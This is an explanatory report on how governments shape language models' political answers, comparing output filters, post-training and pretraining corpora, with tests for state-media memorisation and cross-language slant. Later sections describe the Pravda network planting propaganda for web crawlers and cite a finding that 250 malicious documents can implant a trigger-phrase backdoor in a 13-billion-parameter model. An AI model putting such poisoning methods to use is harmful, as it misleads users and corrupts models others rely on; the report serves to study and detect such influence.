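Slanted answers are harder to attribute than refusals. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. For DeepSeek V3.1, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models locally, so DeepSeek's filters can't explain the difference.

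CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with an expanded set of questions. The model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. CAISI's instructions include looking for foreign influence in Chinese models, so independent replication would be valuable.

The language gap could come from either the pretraining corpus or post-training. Chinese text in the corpus could affect Chinese answers most, but a developer that writes most of its political post-training examples in Chinese will probably also change Chinese answers more than Arabic ones. R1's stock answers also became less common in Korean and Farsi.

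Filters seem a poor explanation for the gap between English and Chinese. Kimi's service blocked almost as many questions in English as in Chinese, while the parameters of K2 Thinking produced a large gap between the languages. However, the two studies tested different versions of Kimi and measured different things.

Results from non-Chinese models show that slanted text does influence models somewhat. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, described China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in simplified Chinese, but not in traditional Chinese. People in mainland China mostly write in simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones.

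The influence of ordinary Chinese text looks fairly small on CAISI's measure. If the American models' rates reflect that influence, it would explain at most about 3 of DeepSeek V3.1's 12 percentage points. The true share could be larger, because DeepSeek may have used more mainland text or filtered its corpus more strictly, and either could have added to the slant before post-training began.

Two other studies suggest that a model can stay slanted after its refusals are removed. In one, the China Media Project, a research organisation, tested R1 in DeepSeek's app, on another company's servers, and as smaller "uncensored" versions on its own computers. It found "guidance", the Party's term for steering public opinion, in all three. But the versions weren't identical, and the smaller ones could have learned the framing from R1's answers, so the slant didn't necessarily come from the pretraining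 data.

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) reached a similar conclusion in *Guided Intelligence*, which reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove such guidance. A filter on the original company's website can't explain that difficulty, but either pretraining or post-training could.

By contrast, the American company CTGT found that a new model it trained on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash didn't inherit the censorship (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). DeepSeek's model responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model responded that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, on 152 pairs of prompts, and didn't establish why the censorship didn't transfer. The result also doesn't show what DeepSeek's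 corpus contributed to the censorship, because CTGT trained its model on outputs rather than on that corpus.

CAISI could have produced better evidence on newer models, since it has continued to run them on its own servers. But its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 in July contain no censorship results.

### How much each method explains

No single percentage would describe all Chinese censorship, because the answer depends on how someone uses the model and what they count.

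| Measured behaviour | Most likely method | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and answers deleted on a company's website | Filters | Strong |
| R1's stock answers and refusals when run privately | Mostly post-training | Strong |
| Refusals in other open-weight Chinese models | Mostly post-training | Moderate |
| Refusals through a programming interface | Mostly post-training, with some filtering | Moderate |
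| False answers and omissions | Post-training and the corpus, in unknown shares | Weak |
| Favourable framing, especially in Chinese | Post-training and the corpus, in unknown shares | Weak |

Comparing R1 with V3 suggests that later training accounts for roughly 87% of R1's stock answers and refusals in the sample. The remaining 13% doesn't necessarily come from the pretraining corpus, because V3 had its own post-training. The 87% estimate can't be extended to other models or to slanted answers.

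The refusals that are easiest to explain may be becoming less important. Yang and colleagues found that refusals declined in Qwen's image models while state-aligned framing increased. Yang and Roberts showed that censored text can create political associations without any post-training, so some of this framing probably comes from the pretraining data.

These estimates concern the technique a developer used and don't show which law, if any, led the developer to use it. A company may fine-tune a model to pass China's tests of the model's answers, to satisfy the annotation rules, or because its managers want to avoid trouble.

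Testing base models could help show whether the corpus causes the censorship. Since V3-Base continues text instead of answering questions, a researcher could give it the opening of an encyclopedia article about the 1989 protests and have it write the rest many times in both languages. If it described the killings but V3 and R1 didn't, post-training would be the likely cause. If V3-Base left them out or repeated the official account, the corpus would be a more likely cause. The researcher would still need to find out whether DeepSeek had removed text about the killings or had collected only what China's censors had left online.

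## Can outsiders detect that a government has shaped the training text?

Outsiders can often find signs that a model learned from state-written text, but they can rarely tell whether a government required its use. The most thorough tests so far found signs of Chinese state media in American models, whose developers were not required to use it. Deleted text is harder to detect than added text because it leaves no phrases for a model to repeat. Outsiders usually need documents from the developer or the government, in addition to the model itself, to identify a government requirement.

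### Searching an open corpus

The most direct test is to search the training text, which outsiders can do only if the developer has published it. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189 million web documents, for overlap with two collections of state-coordinated media. One collection contained 530,694 scripted newspaper articles, like those in the Llama 2 experiment. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries officially approved news.

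The team split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared the sequences. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the similarity of two documents is:

shared sequences / √(sequences in the first × sequences in the second)

Two documents of 400 sequences each would score 0.2 if they shared 80. The team counted any pair scoring at least 0.2 as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Of the sampled pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

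About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. State text therefore makes up a much larger share of a model's training data on Chinese politics than of the corpus as a whole.

Waight and colleagues also found that documents matching state-coordinated media were about 12 times as common as documents matching text from Chinese Wikipedia. They give a larger ratio of 41 to one, but it exaggerates the difference because it counts state text wherever someone has copied it and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site.

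Most of the matching documents share only some passages with a state article. The ten websites with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. The team thinks more of the matches probably come from official wording spreading across the Chinese internet than from newspapers reprinting scripts. A developer that blocked every known government and news site would still have most of this text in its training data.

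CulturaX can serve as a baseline for other corpora. If 10% of another Chinese corpus matched state text, six times the rate in CulturaX, someone probably favoured that text. The cause could still be a quality filter that used state newspapers as its examples of good writing, rather than government intervention.

A rule that excludes documents from the training data would hardly change the match rate. If a developer deleted 5% of the documents in CulturaX, and none of the deleted documents were matches, the rate would rise from 1.64% to 1.73%. An investigator could easily mistake that increase for ordinary variation between web crawls.

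### Completing official phrases

Most commercial developers keep their training data private, so investigators have to look in the model for traces of the text it was trained on. To test whether models had memorised state-coordinated media, Waight and colleagues selected about 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished it from other Chinese web text, and a similar number that were typical of the other text. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's continuation with the real ending.

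The researchers counted how many characters they would have to add, delete or replace to turn one ending into the other, and divided this by the length of the longer ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if the result was below 0.4. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the rates fell by about half.

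One memorised state phrase was a slogan about Xi Jinping Thought, the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds". A memorised ordinary phrase came from the web portal Sina's notice that republishing an article doesn't mean endorsing it.

Memorisation is a better explanation than official slogans being easy to predict. The team searched 9.5 million CulturaX documents for other endings to each phrase's opening. They found only one ending for 44% of the ordinary phrases but for 6% of the state phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess.

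The team also tested longer, three-sentence passages from scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models closely reproduced the second half of 37 different passages. Some of these are weak evidence on their own. For example, a model that had read similar messages could probably complete Xi's message of condolence to Vladimir Putin after a plane caught fire in Moscow in 2019. But Claude Opus also continued a report on new tax laws with the correct next law and its effective date, which would be hard to do without having read the report or another official text with the same details.

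A hypothetical test shows how much chance matters. Suppose that a model completes 80 of 1,000 state phrases (p₁ = 0.08) and 50 of 1,000 ordinary ones (p₂ = 0.05). The difference is 3 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/1,000 + p₂(1 − p₂)/1,000) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points. This interval excludes zero, so the model has probably memorised state phrases at a higher rate. If it had completed only 60 state phrases, the interval would run from −1.0 to 3.0 points, and the test would be inconclusive.

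This calculation assumes the phrases are independent, but official slogans overlap. Two of the memorised phrases Waight and colleagues print as examples are the same slogan, shifted by one word. If each set of 1,000 phrases contained only as much information as 250 independent ones, the standard error would double. The interval in the first case would then run from −1.3 to 7.3 points, making that result inconclusive too.

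Comparing how well one model has memorised state phrases and ordinary phrases is more reliable than comparing two models. A Chinese developer probably uses much more Chinese text than an American one, which should increase memorisation of both kinds of phrase. A wide gap between the two kinds in one model is better evidence that the corpus contains an unusual amount of state text.

### Asking the same question in two languages

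Investigators can also compare a model's answers in two languages, using only a chat window. If Chinese training text affects answers in Chinese most, a corpus slanted towards China's government should make those answers more favourable to it than the English ones.

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages, such as whether Xi is a dictator and whether China's parliament is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in the same language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each answer had come from, then picked the more favourable one. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on 191 questions about other countries.

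The team then tested more models on a larger set of questions, using GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China in 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which would fit Chinese media's sympathetic coverage of both governments.

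These questions were blunter than those most people ask, so the team repeated the test with 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. The Chinese answers were again more favourable. In a sample of political requests from WildChat, half asked for text such as school essays or work documents, and 30% sought information or opinions. Some of the slant may therefore end up in writing that people present as their own.

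The team's last test covered 37 other countries, from Norway to Turkmenistan. At least 70% of the speakers of each country's national language live there, so the country's media probably supply much of the text in that language. The team asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, according to Reporters Without Borders, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little, or the English ones were slightly more favourable.

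This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. People who fear punishment may write cautiously about their leaders, which would slant the text even without state media. A general tendency towards polite answers in some languages is an unlikely explanation, because the pattern didn't appear when the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages.

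A model's answers can also differ between languages because of ordinary information that governments publish, without any attempt at propaganda. Waight and colleagues asked models in 56 languages when children should receive various vaccines. Among countries whose schedule differs from the American one, GPT-4o was more likely to give the local schedule if few people elsewhere spoke the language. The estimated chance of this was 8% for a country with 60% of a language's speakers and about 17% for one with 98%.

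Investigators should be especially careful about inferring a developer's aims from such a test, because they could get those aims backwards. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared open-weight models' responses to Russian disinformation. In Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted it least, and a model adapted for Russian users rejected it most.

A developer could also hide the gap by having its software translate every question into English before the model answers it. The answers would then be equally favourable in every language, but the text that influenced them would still be in the corpus.

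### State influence without a mandate

Positive results on the memorisation and language tests would not show that a Chinese model's developer had followed a mandate, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic also gave positive results. China's rules didn't tell those companies what to train their models on, and Waight and colleagues describe the influence they found as indirect and probably unintentional.

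Comparing Chinese and American models directly doesn't solve this problem. The team found that DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions they asked. But the evidence from R1 and V3 suggests that post-training explains much of R1's behaviour, so the gap is weak evidence about R1's pretraining corpus.

A better test would compare base models that a Chinese developer trained before and after China's data standards took effect in November 2025, and do the same for a foreign developer. Suppose the Chinese developer's models completed 9% of state phrases before the rules and 14% afterwards, while the foreign developer's rose from 6% to 7%. The Chinese developer's increase would be 4 percentage points larger.

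That would be much better evidence than a single high score, but it wouldn't be conclusive. The Chinese developer might have bought a newspaper archive for commercial reasons in the same year, or started following the rules before they took effect. The test also needs base models, which many companies don't release.

### Looking for missing text

China's standards mostly require developers to delete text, and a memorisation test detects deletion poorly. Models can reproduce very little of their training text. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1% for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. If a passage has a 1% chance of being memorised, a model will fail to complete it 99% of the time even if it was in the corpus. One failure is therefore almost no evidence that a developer removed the passage.

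A model's failure to complete many passages is more informative than its failure to complete one. If a corpus contained 300 independent passages about a massacre, each with a 1% chance of being memorised, the chance that a model could complete none of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For an obscure local protest, investigators might struggle to find 300 passages. They would also have to rule out that the model had learned the passages and post-training had suppressed them.

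Anyone who can download a model's parameters can try to tell these explanations apart by retraining it. In O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments, suppressed knowledge returned much sooner than knowledge that filtering had kept out of the training data. Researchers could retrain a model on material about Chinese politics that doesn't mention the event. If the model soon described the event accurately, the information was probably already in the model. If it didn't, that would suggest the original training data lacked the information. Nobody seems to have calibrated this test for political events, though.

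Investigators with access to the corpus could compare the number of pages on a topic with the number they would expect. Suppose 100,000 pages in Common Crawl mention a protest. Olmo 3's cleaning and deduplication kept about 4% of the original documents, so a similar process should leave roughly 4,000 of those pages. If only ten remained, and pages about a comparable uncensored event had survived at the normal rate, someone probably deleted the protest pages deliberately, though not necessarily because of a corpus mandate.

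### Text planted on the open web

A government can also try to influence developers' corpora without regulation, by publishing text for web crawlers to collect. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites that rely heavily on machine translation and target more than 80 countries and regions. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives an estimate of more than 3.6 million articles from the network in a year. Several research groups believe the network mainly aims to influence AI systems, because its sites seem poorly suited to attracting human readers.

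Such text can reach a chatbot's answers through the model's pretraining data or through a live web search, which can let the chatbot quote a page minutes after publication. Blocking a website stops the chatbot from quoting it through search, but doesn't change what the model has already learned.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the audit for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers as repeating the claims when they had identified them as disinformation. They ran their own test on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, giving four copies of each the same 13 prompts in both Manchester and Bern.

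Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim. Nearly all the citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that reputable outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were filling "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few good sources. They found little evidence of deliberate "grooming".

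Their test is good evidence that the problem was smaller than NewsGuard's figure suggested, although 13 prompts is a small sample. It is weaker evidence about training, because a link to a Pravda site shows that a search found the page, whereas a claim learned in pretraining would normally appear without a link. The two explanations can both be true, because a propagandist can exploit a data void by inventing an incident that no other outlet has reported.

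Investigators can test whether a false claim came from web search or from training by asking the same model the same question with search switched off. If the claim disappears, search probably supplied it. If it remains, training is the more likely source, unless the wording of the question prompted the model to invent it. A claim first published after the model's training data ends can't have come from pretraining.

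*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looked for the Pravda network's articles in training data. It found 37 English-language articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly crawl of two billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it. They could matter more on obscure subjects, where there is little other text.

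The researchers couldn't test whether a model had memorised these articles. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, one of the few very large base models available, but its training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its content. They tested older propaganda instead:

| Source | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with the base model |
|---|---|---|
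| An RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No text reproduced |
| Glassbridge, a group of pro-China websites | Many pages, but those checked had no article text | No text reproduced from these pages |
| A press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Probably collected through a press-release site | Reproduced almost word for word |

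The Glassbridge pages were empty because their articles load only when a browser runs a script, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts. The Doppelgänger pages did contain text, but Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. A page's presence in a public crawl is therefore poor evidence that a particular model learned from it.

Reproducing an article also doesn't mean that a model will endorse its claims in other contexts. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it might complete the RT article but call the same story false when continuing a scientific report. To measure how the articles affect the opinions a model expresses, researchers would need to compare answers from models trained with and without them.

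DFRLab warns that only a full and expensive retraining can fix a model once harmful text is in its parameters. That seems too pessimistic about the model's answers, since a short round of fine-tuning can change the opinions it expresses. The warning is more plausible for claims that developers don't correct because nobody has noticed them. DFRLab also cites a finding that 250 malicious documents can compromise a model with 13 billion parameters. But that experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than changing their answers about a war.

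Planted text can also reach a corpus through more trusted websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that linked to the network. Filtering out the Pravda sites would not remove a false claim that an editor had copied into Wikipedia.

### What developers disclose

The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement covers foreign companies that offer a model in the EU and does not exempt open-weight models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries are meant to make training data more transparent and help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

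In the template, developers list the top 10% of the domain names they collected web text from, ranked by amount of content, and describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. They don't have to publish the text, the amount they took from each site or their keyword lists.

Such a summary could show that a state newspaper was one of a developer's larger sources. It wouldn't reveal state text copied to a machinery manufacturer's website, and it could reveal little about deletions. A small dissident website would probably be missing from the list whether or not the developer had excluded it. It would be more suspicious if every large independent newspaper in a language were missing, although many of them block crawlers.

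Some developers disclose more than this. The Allen Institute has published Olmo 3's training corpus and offers OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in its models' answers that appear word for word in the training data. It has also published its processing code, so outsiders can see which pages its filters would remove. The corpus alone would show only the text that the filters kept.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) documents a politically motivated exclusion that outsiders would otherwise have struggled to find. The developers of this multilingual European model filtered Russian state propaganda out of its corpus, including websites under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. They explain that Russian material needed special filtering because most Russian-language web text comes from Russia's domestic legal environment. Critics can disagree with that decision because the developers published it. From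 the model's answers alone, critics couldn't easily have told whether the developers had deleted the text or never collected it.

### What an inspector could check

An inspector at a developer's offices could examine the corpus, the deleted documents, the keyword lists and the contracts with data suppliers. China's standards would make this easier, because they require developers to label data by source and keep records of their checks. But the people who assess compliance are not independent investigators looking for political bias, and they don't have to publish what they find.

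The inspector would also need to confirm that the developer had trained the model on the corpus it showed. The inspector could take a copy of the model saved during training, repeat a short stretch of the training with the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. A large difference would suggest that the records were wrong. Checking randomly chosen stretches this way would take far less computation than repeating the whole run, but it requires cooperation that few companies would offer voluntarily.

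Even with complete access to the data, an inspector may not be able to tell why a developer deleted something. Establishing the reason would take an official instruction, an internal message or an employee's account. Secret instructions are much harder to prove than published rules. When a government publishes its rules, as China does with its standards, outsiders can establish that a mandate exists by reading them, and they need the tests only to find out how developers apply it.

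The table shows what each level of access can reveal about the three methods. None of the first three levels can establish that a government gave an order.

| Access | Corpus mandate | Post-training requirement | Output rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Memorised state phrases and language gaps, but not their cause | Refusals and stock answers, which can resemble filtering | Refusals, error messages and deleted answers |
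| Finished model's parameters | Possible gaps, if knowledge doesn't return quickly in retraining | Censorship that remains without the company's filters | Filters, by comparing the private model with the public service |
| Base model as well | Gaps and slants that existed before post-training | Changes between the base model and the finished one | Changes the developer made through post-training, but not the reason |
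| Data documents | Major sources, and deletions if the developer describes them | Example answers and labelling rules, if the documents include them | Usually little, unless they explain how the developer met the rule |
| Inspection | Deleted text, keyword lists and the share from each source | Training examples, instructions to annotators and scoring rules | Filters, system prompts and test records |

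## What does controlling training text cost, and where does it fail?

Broad filters remove a lot of harmless text along with the forbidden text, and they can make a model worse at recognising what it should refuse. Training a new model on a changed corpus takes months, which is too slow to keep up with a government that can change its official line overnight. Even a perfectly clean corpus doesn't keep out values that come from another company's model or a live web search.

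### What broad filters throw away

A narrow filter can do little damage to a model's general ability. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from the training data without a noticeable loss. Filters aimed at broader subjects have done more damage.

An early case is C4, a collection of English web pages that researchers at Google cleaned for training. They dropped every page containing a word from a blocklist of "bad" words, many of them sexual. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sorted 100,000 of the dropped pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

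The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets and may have treated swearing itself as a sign of African American English, so the real gap could be smaller. A political blocklist could have a similar effect on an ethnic minority. Pages about Uyghur food or music are probably more likely than most to mention a sensitive person or place, so a keyword filter could also leave a model with little training text about the food and music.

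Newer tools make similar mistakes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters for pretraining text and three language models that screen prompts and answers. Two students read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the screening models flagged. The sample over-represented sentences on which the tools disagreed, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower. But the result suggests that replacing a word list with a language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

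Such errors are hard to avoid when forbidden text is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are forbidden, and a filter catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It removes 950 forbidden documents and 19,980 harmless ones, so over 95% of what it removes is harmless. Losing 2% of a corpus hardly matters if the mistakes are random, but it can matter a lot if they mostly affect one subject or group of people.

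*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured how filtering affects ability by comparing 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on differently selected text. Models trained with toxic text such as insults and threats removed produced less of it, but they also did worse on a wide range of question-answering tasks. The loss of text from books may partly explain this, since books were the most toxic source in the data and also among the most useful. A political filter could similarly remove useful text from serious history books, which discuss coups, massacres and separatist movements more than most websites do.

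A regulator could limit the damage from excessive deletion by having assessors inspect a sample of the deleted text. This would be cheap, since a few thousand documents would be enough to reveal the worst mistakes. China's sampling test covers only the text that remains, so a developer that deletes far too much can still pass it.

### Why a model may need to read forbidden text

A model has to recognise a forbidden request before it can refuse it. Chinese internet users have written "May 35th" to refer to 4 June 1989 without alerting censors. A model trained on text that never explained the phrase might treat it as a mistaken date and help a user write a poem in memory of that day.

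In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with toxic text. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up 0 to 25% of the corpus. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups. Lower scores are better.

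| Correction after pretraining | Clean corpus | Corpus with 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on comparisons (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts a model's internal calculations away from toxicity while it generates text. The model whose training text included 4chan was at first more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but it was less toxic after every correction. With strong steering applied to both, attempts to trick the models into harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% of the time on the clean-text model.

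Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents each concept as a direction among its internal numbers, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the two directions, each with length 1. A value of 0 means the concept is separate from all the others, and a value of 1 means it lies on the same line as another. In a tiny test model, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more text about it. If a model's representations of toxicity and medicine overlap, suppressing toxicity also damages its medical answers. A model trained on enough toxic text can represent the two separately.

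The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. In the larger models, training with 4chan data made simple classifiers only about one percentage point more accurate, on average, at recognising toxic text from the models' internal activations. The benefit of adding toxic text also peaked when it made up around 10 to 15% of the corpus.

Political text may work differently from insults, because a reader may need to know history to spot a banned argument but can often spot an insult from one sentence. Still, Tice and colleagues' model trained on extra stories of harmful AIs behaved better than expected after post-training. If political text has the same effect, the 4% of failing items that China's sampling test allows could make a model easier to correct.

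One possible solution is to keep forbidden text out of the main model's training data and use it to train a separate classifier that screens questions and answers. China's standard already expects companies to build such classifiers. The classifier works when a company runs the model on its own servers, but a person who downloads the model can run it without the classifier.

Developers could also keep the forbidden text and label it, so that the model learns to recognize it. Li, Chen and colleagues tried two labelling methods from earlier research. The methods cut toxicity on ToxiGen from 41.4 to 19.0 and 22.0, but barely reduced it on a second test. Labelling is promising but unreliable, and a rule requiring developers to delete the text would prevent them from labelling it instead.

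### When the official line changes overnight

Suppose a government arrests a defence minister whom state media have praised for ten years. Newspapers can call him a traitor the next morning, but the country's chatbots will still describe him as a hero because they were trained on the earlier coverage.

The quickest response is to add the former defence minister's name to a keyword list, which companies can do within hours. Under the standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, the list should be updated at least once a week. The chatbot then avoids praising him, but it may also refuse to say who was defence minister last year. An operator can get a proper answer the same day by adding the official announcement to the system prompt.

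Under the standard, companies should update their test questions at least monthly. Until they add a question about the minister, a model could praise him and still pass the test.

Fine-tuning takes longer, though mostly because of the people involved. A common rule of thumb for the computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ per second in practice, so the training takes about 20 minutes on one chip. If each example takes ten minutes to write and review, ten people need about two weeks to produce all 5,000. A company in a hurry could use far fewer, since Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 examples to make a model censor one subject. The standard also calls for a new in-house safety assessment after an important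 update, which could add several days.

Pretraining the same model on 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's main mix, would take over two million times as much computation, or about 33 days on 1,000 H100 chips if nothing goes wrong. Real runs have taken longer. Olmo 3's largest version took 47 days to finish base training. According to the cloud company immers.cloud, Yandex spent 65 days training YaLM-100B on 800 older chips in 2022.

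| Change | Likely response time | Answers about the minister |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Hours, or up to a week | Refusals, even to harmless questions |
| System prompt | Hours | The new official account |
| Test questions | Up to a month | Unchanged until the company retrains the model |
| Fine-tuning | Two days to two weeks | The new account in most answers |
| New pretraining run | Two months or more | Depends on how much of the old praise remains |

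The fine-tuning and pretraining times are rough estimates, and the pretraining estimate leaves out the work of preparing the new corpus. That work would be difficult because the web would contain ten years of praise for the minister and only a few weeks of condemnation. The developer would need a classifier to separate the two, and the government would have to publish a lot of new text.

Fine-tuning an old model doesn't fully replace pretraining a new one. Longpre and colleagues found that models did worse on tasks from a different period than their pretraining text, and that even substantial fine-tuning didn't eliminate the loss. The problem was worse in larger models. The study tested tasks such as classifying news and tweets, not opinions of politicians, but old associations could plausibly survive fine-tuning too. For example, the fine-tuned chatbot might call the minister a traitor when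 asked directly but still make him the hero of a short story.

A government can get around much of the delay by combining the methods. It can order a keyword block immediately, fine-tuning within weeks, and a revised corpus for the next model. Continued pretraining on the new coverage could also help, since Waight and colleagues changed Llama 2's answers with only 6,400 examples of scripted news. These methods should work for chatbots that run on company servers, but they can't change copies of the old model that people have already downloaded.

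### Russian models built on Qwen

A developer can avoid most of the cost of pretraining by starting from another company's parameters, but the new model inherits the effects of a corpus the developer didn't choose. bne IntelliNews reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, tested five leading Russian models and concluded that all except Sberbank's GigaChat were built on Alibaba's Qwen.

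| Model | Company | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Alice AI | Yandex | Qwen3-235B |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B |
| Cotype | MTS | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| BerryLM | Wildberries | A Qwen model |
| GigaChat | Sberbank | Trained from scratch |

The companies' own documents support much of this. Yandex wrote that a full training cycle starting from Qwen's parameters took "an order of magnitude less time" than one starting from random numbers. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) links to similar documentation from T-Bank and MTS, and adds that Sberbank's engineers modelled GigaChat's design on China's DeepSeek. Copying a model's design doesn't carry over its values, because those are in its parameters.

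How much a Russian model inherits from a Chinese one depends on whether its developer started from the base version or the post-trained version. Yandex built an earlier model on the base version of Qwen 2.5, so that model inherited the influence of Alibaba's corpus but not of its post-training. T-Pro 2.0 was built on Qwen3-32B, whose base version Alibaba hasn't published, so it presumably inherited both.

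Later training can overwrite some of this. According to a model page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, T-Bank's earlier T-Pro 1.0 came from continued pretraining on over 100 billion tokens of Russian text. That is less than 1% of the roughly 18 trillion tokens used to pretrain Qwen 2.5, but text has more influence when it comes last in training. The distilled Qwen models that Naseh and colleagues tested in English had also lost nearly all their stock answers about China.

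There is little direct evidence of Chinese views in the Russian models. In April 2026, www1.ru's *Censorship Found in Telegram's Built-in AI Message Editor* reported that the editor refused certain topics the way Chinese chatbots do. The article presumes that the editor runs on Qwen3, and a separate filter could also explain the refusals.

In an informal test on the forum LessWrong, a user called iva put 21 sensitive questions about China to a large Qwen3 model and 21 about Russia to GigaChat 3. Qwen3 gave 19 answers favourable to the Chinese Communist Party in each of two languages. GigaChat gave three favourable to Russia, all in Russian. Another AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the exact numbers mean little, but the gap suggests that a developer who starts from a finished Qwen model has a lot of pro-Party bias to undo.

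Russia's planned values assessment would probably miss most of the Chinese censorship that remained in a retrained Chinese model. It will test for Russian values, so its designers have little reason to include questions about Tiananmen Square. A Chinese model may also do well on some of the questions without much retraining. The Kyiv Independent reports that DeepSeek used Kremlin terminology, such as "special military operation" for the 2022 invasion, in 29% of its answers in Russian.

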